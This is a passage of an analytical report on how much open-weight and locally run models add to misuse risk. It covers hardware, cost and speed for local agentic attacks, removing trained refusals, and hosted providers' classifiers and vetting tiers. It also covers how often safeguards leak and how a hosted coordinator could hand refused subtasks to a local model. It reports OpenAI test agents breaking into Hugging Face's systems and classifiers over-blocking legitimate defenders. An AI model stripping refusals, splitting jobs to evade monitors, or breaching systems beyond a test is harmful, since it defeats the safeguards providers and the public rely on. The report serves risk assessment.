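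It is unclear how much of this misuse depends on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues find that AI's use in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe it is. Wallace and colleagues mention reports of criminals using existing language models, including hosted ones, to write phishing messages. A single phishing email looks much like an ordinary business email, so a hosted model may not refuse to write one. If so, a local model helps mainly with large campaigns, where the provider of a hosted model might notice the pattern.

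Better models could make some of these crimes more effective. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. A fraudster who now sends identical emails might gain a lot from a model that can keep up a convincing exchange with each victim for weeks. Charity fundraising and fraud both depend on persuading strangers to give money, so the results against professional fundraisers are also a reason to worry about fraud. The lag may delay the most convincing scams by some months, but ordinary ones are already possible.

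### When the lag protects

Suppose a harm requires a level of capability c. The lag offers protection only while

best open-weight model < c ≤ best closed model

If c, the level of capability a harm requires, is at or below that of the best open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can already get the capability without safeguards. If c is above the level of the best closed model, nobody has the capability yet, so the lag delays nothing. The lag therefore protects only against harms that require capability between those two levels, near the frontier.

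By this rule, the lag still gives some protection against long attacks on computer networks and against the hardest exploits. It gives almost none against bulk fraud, and probably little against political persuasion, where tuning can make up for a smaller model. In biology, open-weight models can already supply much of the written knowledge, but nobody has established how much AI help a novice would need to succeed in a laboratory, so any given lag is a poor basis for confidence.

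## From the best open-weight model to one that runs locally

The lags measured so far are for the best open-weight models, which most computers are far too small to run. In 2025, models that fitted on a gaming graphics card trailed the closed frontier by six to twelve months, while the best open-weight models trailed it by three or four months. Anyone who rents a server to run the best open-weight models can avoid most of the extra delay.

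### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory that its processor can read quickly, because it reads them again for every token it writes. The space they take up is

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

An uncompressed model typically uses two bytes per parameter. Storing each parameter less precisely, in one byte or half a byte, makes the model smaller and may make it slightly worse.

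The formula closely predicts the size of GLM-5.3. Z.AI's repository lists 753 billion parameters, nearly all stored at one byte each and about two billion at two bytes. The formula therefore gives 755 GB, and the stored files take up 756 GB. Some accounts give 744 billion parameters, which SemiAnalysis traces to the headline figure for an earlier model with the same design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for that model, and Z.AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists 320 billion for the smaller relative of GLM-5.3.

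A running model also needs working memory, mostly to store what it has computed about the text in its context window. CloudPrice's *GLM 5.3* adds 20% to the size of the weights for this and estimates that GLM-5.3 needs 1,808 GB at two bytes per parameter. That allowance is reasonable for short conversations. In oMLX's *GLM-4.7-Flash-5bit*, a 30-billion-parameter model whose weights should take about 19 GB used 19.8 GB with 1,000 tokens in its context window and 21.1 GB with 4,000.

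Agents fill their context windows with files and test results, so they can need much more memory. In Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026), a graphics card with 32 GB of memory ran one model with a context of 32,000 tokens but could not load it with 64,000.

The table compares four models with three kinds of hardware: a 24 GB graphics card, a workstation with 256 GB of memory, and a rented server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, which together have about 2,300 GB. The last two columns include the 20% allowance.

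| Model | Weights at one byte | Weights at half a byte | Smallest hardware at one byte | Smallest hardware at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | None of the three | Rented server |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 GB | 377 GB | Rented server | Rented server |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 GB | 160 GB | Rented server | Workstation |
| About 30 billion parameters | 30 GB | 15 GB | Workstation | Graphics card |

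Moonshot published Kimi K3 at about half a byte per parameter, so the original version fits on the server. According to i-SCOOP, Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, but one person needs far less capacity than a company serving thousands of customers. The copy of the model card on Dell's site lists a B300 server as compatible.

Some hobbyists link several small machines together. In *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, a user on Nvidia's developer forum describes running GLM-5.2 this way. The four desktop machines have 128 GB of memory each, which together is enough for the compressed weights but not for a long context too. The user made room by deleting about 15% of the model's parameters, and had not yet tested how well the reduced model could program.

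### The second lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in late July 2025. OpenAI's o1, released just under eight months earlier, had scored 52. The small model still scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, at 71% to 75%.

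Epoch measured this lag from the closed frontier, so it already includes the lag of the best open-weight models:

lag of a small local model = lag of the best open-weight model + time a small model takes to match it

Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of 3.5 months that October. The 6 to 12 month lag for small models already includes that delay, so a small model needed roughly another 2.5 to 8.5 months to match the best open-weight models.

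A year's lag makes a large difference on long tasks. If time horizons double every four months, a model twelve months behind the best closed model has one-eighth of its time horizon, for example one hour instead of eight.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. This matters when comparing scores. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog whose figures deserve some caution, reports that Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software. CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2, which is about 28 times larger. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', and the benchmark is public. These facts are more likely to explain the small model's higher score than better programming ability is.

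As of late November 2026, Epoch's list of its open-weight research included no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The best substitute is the score of GLM-5.3 Flash, which is small enough to run on an expensive workstation. Internet Info Agency's *Zhipu AI Open-Sources GLM-5.3-Flash Multimodal Model with 320B Total Parameters* (2026) reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index when Z.AI released it on 26 August. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 60 for the full GLM-5.3, 53 for GLM-5.2 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. These scores can't be compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 55, which comes from a later version of the index.

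Coding tests suggest that Flash was about four months behind. *Add evaluation results*, a contribution to its Hugging Face page, lists Flash at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 63.4% on DeepSWE. Moonshot's table lists GPT-5.5, released in April, at 83.4% and 67%. Developers supplied or selected many of these figures, so four months is an optimistic estimate.

CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If Flash is at least as capable as GLM-5.2, as its index score suggests, it was at most about eight months behind closed models at release. The four-to-eight-month range applies to general ability, and Flash could be further behind on cyberattacks or biology.

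### Renting instead of owning

A model run on a rented server still counts as local. Someone who rents a server can run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 instead of a 30-billion-parameter model, so the second lag mostly disappears. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 processors.

However, a cloud provider that rents out a server has an account for the customer and usually a payment record. The provider can shut the server down after a complaint, and investigators can request its records. These controls are much weaker than a classifier that reads every request, and they mostly work after the fact. But they give the authorities a lead they wouldn't have if the model ran on a computer in someone's home.

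An agent that tried to set up a model unprompted would face the same obstacle. It would need a cloud account and a way to pay, or access to a large enough machine belonging to someone else. But many ordinary gaming computers could hold a model of 30 billion parameters.

Buying access to GLM-5.3 from a hosting company avoids the hardware problem. CloudPrice lists several companies that sell it, mostly at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. But this is a hosted service with a different provider, so its success rate belongs in S.

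### Speed

How fast a model writes depends on how many of its parameters it uses for each token. Large open-weight models are usually mixtures of experts, which means they consist of many parts and activate only a few at a time. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion, and Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion. The computer has to store all of them, since the next token may need different ones, but it reads only the active ones. For one user, this sets an approximate limit:

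tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

An RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card, reads about 1,000 GB per second from its memory. A 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, stored at half a byte per parameter, has to read 13.5 GB per token, which limits it to about 75 tokens per second. Intelligibberish reports actual speeds of 30 to 40 tokens per second for that model, and 100 to 120 for a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only 3 billion of them per token.

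Larger models are slower on hardware that an individual might own. jyn.dev cites a user who ran Flash at about 20 tokens per second on a roughly $6,000 graphics card. *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 + DFlash2 on 4× DGX Spark (TP4)* reports a best-case peak of 69 tokens per second on four linked desktop machines. The reduced GLM-5.2 on the four-machine cluster generated 20 to 22 tokens per second and processed about 500 input tokens per second. By comparison, Z.AI's own service generates 90 tokens per second with GLM-5.3.

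Twenty tokens per second is faster than most people read, so a person chatting with the model would hardly mind. An agent gets through vastly more text. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, most of which an agent would normally spend rereading earlier material. The time for one attempt is

time = input tokens ÷ reading speed + output tokens ÷ writing speed

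Suppose 95 million of the tokens are input and five million are output. On the four-machine cluster, reading the input at 500 tokens per second takes 53 hours and writing the output at 21 tokens per second takes another 66, so the attempt lasts about five days. If the software can save and reuse its work on 90% of the input, reading falls to about five hours and the whole attempt to about three days.

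If each attempt takes five days, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts would need about seven weeks on average to succeed. Running several attempts at once shortens this somewhat. *local ai registry*, a collection of user measurements, lists a machine with two 96 GB cards running DeepSeek's V4 Flash. It wrote 58 tokens per second for a single job and 155 in total when handling up to four jobs at once, which is less than three times the single-job speed.

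A data-centre processor gains far more from handling many jobs at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300* reports 34,534 tokens per second on each processor while every user still receives 50 per second. At 50 tokens per second, the five million output tokens take 28 hours. A renter could run ten attempts at once in little more time than one.

### Cost

At SemiAnalysis's price of $0.018 per million tokens, a 100-million-token attempt costs $1.80. According to SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5.3 744B*, the price covers input and output together and is calculated from the hourly cost of a processor. The price therefore assumes that the processor is always busy, and one person's agent could not keep it that busy.

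The same figures imply that each processor costs about $2.24 an hour:

34,534 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.018 ≈ $2.24

Eight of them cost about $18 an hour, so a single 28-hour attempt costs about $500. Running ten attempts at once lowers the cost to about $50 each, close to what AISI's runs with GLM-5.2 cost at list prices. A small customer would probably pay more per hour than SemiAnalysis assumes.

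Owning the hardware is not expensive per attempt either. Apple's 256 GB Mac Studio starts at about $9,500, according to jyn.dev. Spread over three years, that is around $9 a day before electricity, or about $60 for a week-long attempt. The buyer has to pay the $9,500 upfront, but time is the more serious disadvantage.

Speed matters most when an attack has a deadline. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to turn each set of published Firefox fixes into a working exploit. If those runs went at the speed of Z.AI's service, a machine writing 21 tokens per second would take roughly two to nine days. Some users would have installed the update by then. On a task without a deadline, a slow machine succeeds as often as a fast one but takes longer.

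### What a model loses in compression

Moderate compression seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter instead of two and reproduced Z.AI's published scores on science questions and competition mathematics. However, Z.AI appears to serve the one-byte version too. If its published scores came from that version, the match is not evidence about how one byte compares with two.

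Compression to half a byte per parameter is riskier unless the developer planned for it. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at that precision from the fine-tuning stage onward, so its published scores already include any loss. Someone who compresses GLM-5.3 or Flash after release gets a model that Z.AI did not test. Deleting parameters, as the forum user did with GLM-5.2, also has an unknown effect.

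A small loss of reliability per step compounds over a long attack. If the success rate per step falls from 96% to 95%, the completion rate over 32 steps falls from 27% to 19%. The original model's scores are therefore an upper estimate of U for a heavily compressed copy.

### What a model loses with its refusals

Removing refusals could also damage a model, because it changes weights that the model may use for other things. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is the best evidence that this damage is avoidable, since retraining nearly eliminated refusals without lowering general ability. But other people's alterations may be cruder than OpenAI's, and a result for one model doesn't show how much the loss varies across models.

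CAISI tested no altered versions, so its assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't support a figure for the loss in altered copies of current models. OpenAI's experiment doesn't support one either.

Even without that figure, it is possible to work out how large the loss would have to be to matter. Let d be the share of its success rate that a model loses when someone removes its refusals. The altered model still adds capability if U(1 − d) is greater than qF, which means

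d < 1 − qF/U

If F = 0.8, U = 0.4 and one attempt in ten gets past the hosted safeguards, the altered model would have to lose 80% of its success rate before it stopped adding anything. The margin is smaller when the local model is weaker. For Kimi K3 on AISI's 32-step attack, U was about 0.1 and F about 0.65, so a 35% loss would be enough to cancel the benefit.

An attacker can use the original model unaltered, and keep its full ability, when it doesn't refuse the task, as with GLM-5.2 on exploit building. When the model does refuse, removing refusals can raise the success rate from zero, as with gpt-oss on biology, which would matter much more than a small loss of general ability.

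### Lag by size and hardware

The lags below are for the original models because the effect of removing their refusals is uncertain. The hardware estimates are mostly more certain than the lags, because the memory figures follow from published parameter counts.

| Model size | Hardware | Approximate lag | Confidence in the hardware | Confidence in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | Rented server, half a byte per parameter | 4 months on general tests, at least 6 on long agentic work | High | Medium |
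| 753 billion (GLM-5.3) | Rented server, one byte | 4 to 7 months on cyberattack tests, longer on sustained attacks | High | Medium |
| 753 billion, with some parameters deleted | Four linked desktop machines | At least as long as the original's | Medium: one user's report, for GLM-5.2 | Low: no test of the reduced model |
| 320 billion (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 256 GB workstation, half a byte | 4 to 8 months on general tests | Medium: it fits, but long contexts may not | Low |
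| About 30 billion | 24 GB graphics card, half a byte | 6 to 12 months on general tests, probably more on agentic work | High for short contexts, low for long ones | Medium for 2025, low for late 2026 |

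## What hosted services actually block

A local model adds capability only if its success rate, U, is higher than S, the rate a person can already get from hosted services with their safeguards on. S is close to the best closed model's unrestricted success rate for most work, but it is much lower for advanced cyberattack work and sensitive biology because the leading providers now reserve those abilities for vetted customers.

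### How OpenAI sorts requests

Attackers and defenders often need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The user may want to fix the flaws or exploit them, and the request looks the same either way.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into three levels:

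- Low-risk dual-use requests are ordinary or educational security work that could also help an attacker.
- High-risk dual-use requests include complex exploitation, automated vulnerability research and large-scale scanning.
- Harmful actions include stealing passwords or data and running malware on other people's systems.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests, give limited answers to high-risk ones, and refuse harmful actions. A fast classifier also screens each conversation for cybersecurity content, and a slower model then assigns that content a risk level. OpenAI uses the results to block answers, send some risky requests to a less capable model, and keep a record for each account, which can lead to a warning or a ban.

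A simple refusal rate would miss some of this. A request routed to a weaker model still gets an answer, and a customer with a clean record may be allowed more than one with several warnings. S therefore depends on the customer as well as the model.

In February 2026 these rules were fairly permissive. Anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default, and only people who frequently made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. OpenAI has been stricter with its later, more capable models.

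### What vetting unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved people and organisations. Daybreak Blue provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards on cybersecurity requests, for work like reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained for security work, including building exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Users must verify their identity, make legal declarations, keep to approved uses and accept monitoring. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key.

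OpenAI measured how often each version completes requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine:

| Version | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers | 57.3% |
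| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers | 95.0% |

The public version blocks nearly every request in this test. Removing the system-level safeguards raises the share of requests that get through by only half a percentage point, so the refusals trained into the model must account for almost all of the blocking. The classifiers may still help against people who get past those refusals, but a test like this is unlikely to show that.

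OpenAI wrote these requests and graded the answers itself, and a model can complete a request without succeeding at it. A refusal rate from one set of requests may also be a poor guide to another. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2% of OpenAI's advanced requests, but it readily built exploits on ExploitBench, where the target is a test copy of part of a browser, and did better there than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

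OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a group of testers would have access to its advanced cyber abilities at first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. Fortune (2026) reports that initial access was limited to a handful of partners. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocks exploit creation. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

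Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

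According to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Programmers who call the model from their own software get a blocked response unless they set up the switch to Opus themselves. The average could be this low even if security researchers trigger the classifiers in most of their sessions.

By September Anthropic was allowing the public to do more. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as they already could with Opus 5. Vetted life scientists can apply for looser limits on biology, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for cybersecurity. Large companies can also buy Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest fixes.

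Under these rules, a local model adds less for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The public can now get help finding flaws from a leading hosted model, so a local model that is nearly as good adds little. Providers block most exploit building, so even a much weaker local model may add something there.

### CAISI's refusal tests

CAISI used three sets of requests to test what GLM-5.2 refuses. The first was 30 single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, including planning, exploit writing, sabotage and evasion of defences. Because much security work has legitimate uses, CAISI gave every request an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Other AI models graded whether each response fully complied and how much relevant detail it contained. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests.

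The second set was ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before it refused or a safeguard stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious.

The third set contained sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the US models, and in greater detail. CAISI ran the US models with all the safeguards the public encounters, and GLM-5.2 as someone would run it after downloading it. The graders scored compliance and detail, not accuracy. The result is therefore good evidence that US providers block more of these questions, but weak evidence about how much GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone.

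CAISI's results are a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because an uncensored copy would presumably answer many of the malicious requests and biology questions that the original refuses.

Building exploits may not require a local model. If a company hosts GLM-5.2 without extra safeguards, any customer can use it to build exploits as well as they could with a local copy, so the local copy adds nothing. If every host blocks this work, the local copy adds almost all of U. CAISI warns that hosted versions may behave differently from the copy it tested, so its results don't show whether hosts block exploit building.

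A host that doesn't screen requests may still keep records and close accounts. In that case the main advantage of a local copy would be privacy.

### The version tested and the version people get

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models with some of the closed models' safeguards switched off, as CAISI did in its capability tests. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but notes that its results reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) also reports tests of Anthropic's public models with the safeguards off.

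Such scores are good estimates of F but misleading as estimates of S. For example, in Z.AI's ExploitBench results, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, a gap of almost 24 points. But someone who asks Fable 5 to build an exploit gets Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1% in CAISI's test, about 16 points below GLM-5.3.

The lead over what a customer gets is probably larger, because CAISI also switched off Opus 4.8's system-level safeguards. However, the scores come from different testers, and another hosted service might be more useful to the same person than Fable 5. The comparison still shows that a weaker model can be the better choice on a blocked task. For someone limited to the public version of Fable 5, the lag on exploit building is effectively negative.

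Axios reported that GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 on ExploitBench, while eWeek's account of Z.AI's results named Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, so either name could describe the one that Z.AI compared with its own. A reader who sees "Fable 5" would reasonably assume that the public can get that score, though Anthropic's safeguards are meant to prevent that.

Safety tests often have the opposite problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists attempts to get past its refusals, but these tests were run without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer of its protection. Someone who combined the capability and refusal scores would overestimate both what Astra can do for an ordinary user and how often its safeguards fail.

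### How much can leak through

Determined attackers can get past safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in those of every system it had tested by late 2025. The leak rate q is therefore above zero, but it varies too much for a single figure to be useful. The institute found that some providers protect their models far better than others, and that safeguards are usually stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds. More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards.

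The institute also found that safeguards on the best systems were improving rapidly. It tested two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the earlier model's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later model's. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, so q can be high for an expert and close to zero for a novice using the same service.

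OpenAI's figures also vary widely. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for advanced security work. On a separate set of requests designed to get past refusals, Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%. Some of the requests in this second set may have come from attempts to defeat older models, which would put Sol at a disadvantage. If OpenAI left out its production classifiers here, as it did in the tests in Astra's system card, the share that gets through in production is lower than these results suggest.

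These figures can still serve as rough values of q. The local model adds capability when U/F is greater than q. In the cyberattack results, U/F was about 0.15 for Kimi K3 attacking a simulated company network and about 0.25 for GLM-5.3 building complete exploits.

| Assumed q | Based on | Kimi K3, network attack | GLM-5.3, complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | Sol, advanced security requests | Adds capability | Adds capability |
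| 0.085 | Astra, requests designed to get past refusals | Adds capability | Adds capability |
| 0.41 | Sol, requests designed to get past refusals | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |

The local models' advantage in the middle row is smaller than it looks, because both ratios use earlier closed models for F, which were less capable than Astra. If Astra without safeguards succeeded every time, the ratios would fall to about 0.10 and 0.12, just above 0.085. The local models would then add one to four percentage points to the success rate, well within the uncertainty of the figures.

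How good the answers are once someone gets past a safeguard is also unclear. The UK AI Security Institute found that these answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. CAISI found that publicly known bypass methods often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. S may therefore be close to qF for an expert who finds a good method, but well below it for someone who copies an old one.

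Long jobs give a provider more chances to notice a problem. If each message had an independent 1% chance of triggering a block, 99% of single questions would get through, but only about 5% of 300-message jobs would. Real blocks are not independent, since a job that looks innocent at the start may continue to look innocent. Even so, a q measured on single questions is likely to be too high for a long attack.

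A provider can also close an account partway through a job, so someone planning a months-long operation might prefer a local model even if it succeeds less often.

Because q is so uncertain, a single figure for added capability would be misleading. It is better to calculate at least two, one for a person who asks directly and one for a skilled person who keeps trying. A local model adds the most for people who can set one up but can't get past a provider's safeguards. It is unclear how many people fit that description, since both tasks take some technical skill.

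### When safeguards stop defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyberattack test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping.

A less capable model helped here because it didn't refuse the work. An investigator may have to show a model the intruder's code and ask what it does, which a classifier can flag as a request for help with an attack. But an investigator has no malicious purpose to state, so even an unaltered GLM-5.2 would probably seldom refuse.

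The case is one company's account of one incident, so it doesn't establish that every US service would have refused. It is still useful evidence that S can be low for legitimate work. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests because the company has chosen a wide safety margin.

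OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor show why this is hard to avoid. On a test set of borderline cases and examples that an earlier version had missed, the monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user messages and 88.8% of the risky answers. But only 37.1% of the messages it flagged, and 24.1% of the answers, were really risky. The rates for everyday traffic could be quite different, because OpenAI chose the test examples to be difficult.

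OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more of the dangerous requests. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt fewer defenders but let more attackers through. Vetting customers can reduce this tradeoff because a provider can relax the safeguards for approved defenders without changing them for everyone else.

S rises towards F for an approved defender, so a local model adds little to the success rate. S stays low for everyone else, so a local model can add as much for an independent researcher without approval as for a criminal with the same skills and hardware.

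Vetting also gives approved defenders a head start. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious users can use it in practice. During that time, defenders can fix flaws using models that the public cannot fully use. The head start helps unvetted organisations less. Daybreak Blue now covers responding to break-ins, but a company that discovers one before it is approved must either wait for approval or use a model that will help immediately.

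## What a stronger coordinating agent contributes

A hosted agent connected to a local model can plan the work, hand over the parts it refuses to do, and check the results, so the pair might finish jobs that the local model would fail alone. On ordinary tasks, pairing a strong model with a weak one has closed between 44% and 95% of the performance gap between them. The gain is likely to be smaller on tasks the strong model refuses, because it helps most when it can see the whole job.

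### Dividing a job between two models

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) paired OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o with open-weight models small enough to run on a personal computer, to reduce the cost of answering questions about long financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. Only the local model had access to the full document.

Suppose the task is to calculate a company's depreciation as a share of its revenue. GPT-4o writes a short program that cuts the report into pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as "Find the total revenue for 2015." The local model works through the pieces, many at once, and skips any that don't contain the answer. GPT-4o then combines the results, or sends out another round of instructions if something is missing.

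A Llama model with eight billion parameters answered 44.4% of the questions correctly by itself and 70.9% when GPT-4o coordinated it. GPT-4o scored 72.4% when it read the documents itself. Coordination therefore added 26.5 percentage points to the local model's score (P − U), but the pair scored 1.5 points lower than GPT-4o alone (P − S), as one would expect when nothing is blocked.

Part of the gain came from how GPT-4o divided the work. When the two models simply chatted, they scored 63.0%. Narayan and colleagues attributed the shortfall to small models losing track of instructions with several parts and getting confused by long texts. In a separate test with a three-billion-parameter model, splitting such instructions into single requests raised performance by 56 points. A good coordinator can work around both weaknesses without making the local model more capable.

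This fails below a minimum model size. With local models of about one billion parameters, the pair recovered only half of GPT-4o's performance. These experiments also used models that are now old, and the local model only had to find facts in a text.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested newer small models on 30 tasks that require tools. The best open-weight model overall, with 26 billion parameters, completed every task that needed a single tool call, while GPT-5 completed 97.8%. On tasks that required choosing the next step from an earlier result, the open-weight model scored 53.3% and GPT-5 scored 51.1%. On long plans with several constraints to track, the open-weight model scored zero and GPT-5 about 10%. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can therefore do many short steps about as well as GPT-5, and would mainly need a coordinator for planning. A coordinator that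 plans no better than GPT-5 would add little.

### Better coordination or just more computing

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among several subagents that search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. For example, it listed the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while Opus 4 alone searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

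This result is weaker evidence for delegation than it seems, because the subagents also let the system do far more work. Such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic gives no score for Sonnet 4 working alone with the same number of tokens, so nobody can calculate P − U from these results. Someone with only a local model could also run many copies of it, and any gain from doing so would count toward U.

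*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this advantage by giving single agents and teams equal computing budgets. Across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. With a central coordinator, performance rose by 80.8% on financial analysis, where agents can study news, company filings and operations separately. It fell by 50.3% on a planning game in which each move depends on the last, and by 19.2% on command-line work.

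A long cyberattack is more like the planning game, since an intruder can't use a password before finding it. In most of these teams all the agents used the same model, so the results don't rule out a benefit from a much stronger coordinator. But they show that splitting up a sequential job hurts performance, and the coordinator has to make up that loss before the pair gains anything.

### Planner or worker

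The local model's lag would hardly matter if the coordinator mattered much more than the subagent, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested subagents of different sizes with an eight-billion-parameter coordinator. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, calculating and reading files, the system scored 23.0% with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0% with eight billion and 23.6% with 32 billion. *OptAgent* (2026) reports a similar result from 25 pairings of coordinators and specialists that managed buildings.

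Kim and colleagues found the opposite on a web research benchmark. For all three developers whose models they tested, strong subagents under a weak coordinator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong subagents scored 42%, while a team of all strong models scored 32%.

The difference probably comes from the subagents' tasks. Żywot and colleagues gave theirs narrow jobs, such as running a search or executing code, which a very small model can manage. Web research leaves more of the judgement to the subagent. Their results also suggest that planning can only partly make up for a weak subagent. When the coordinator didn't reason before acting, the smallest subagents scored 7.9% and the largest 13.3%.

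### Advice during the job

In the reverse arrangement, the cheap model runs the job and gets help from a stronger one. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two of Google's Gemini models. Alone, the cheaper model fixed 18% of a set of software bugs and the stronger one fixed 62%. A plan from the stronger model at the start raised the cheaper model's score to only 24%. With a small control program trained to choose when to request advice, the score rose to 48%, with fewer than three consultations per bug.

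More than half of those consultations came just before the cheaper model submitted its work. Working alone, it had failed mainly because it didn't check its results properly, and the adviser caught many of these mistakes. In 58% of the remaining failures, the cheaper model received relevant advice and ignored it.

The table compares these results with those of Narayan and colleagues. The last column shows the fraction of the gap between the two models that the pair closed, (P − U) / (F − U).

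| Task | Weaker model alone | Pair | Stronger model alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on documents, 8-billion-parameter local model | 44.4% | 70.9% | 72.4% | 95% |
| Questions on documents, 3-billion-parameter local model | 21.3% | 66.2% | 72.4% | 88% |
| Customer service | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 81% |
| Fixing software bugs | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 68% |
| Command-line work | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 44% |

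The pairs closed most of the gap on reading documents and the least on command-line work, which is the closest of these tasks to a cyberattack. Only the document tests used local models. Both Gemini models are closed and come from the same developer, and a local model might respond differently to advice from an unrelated model.

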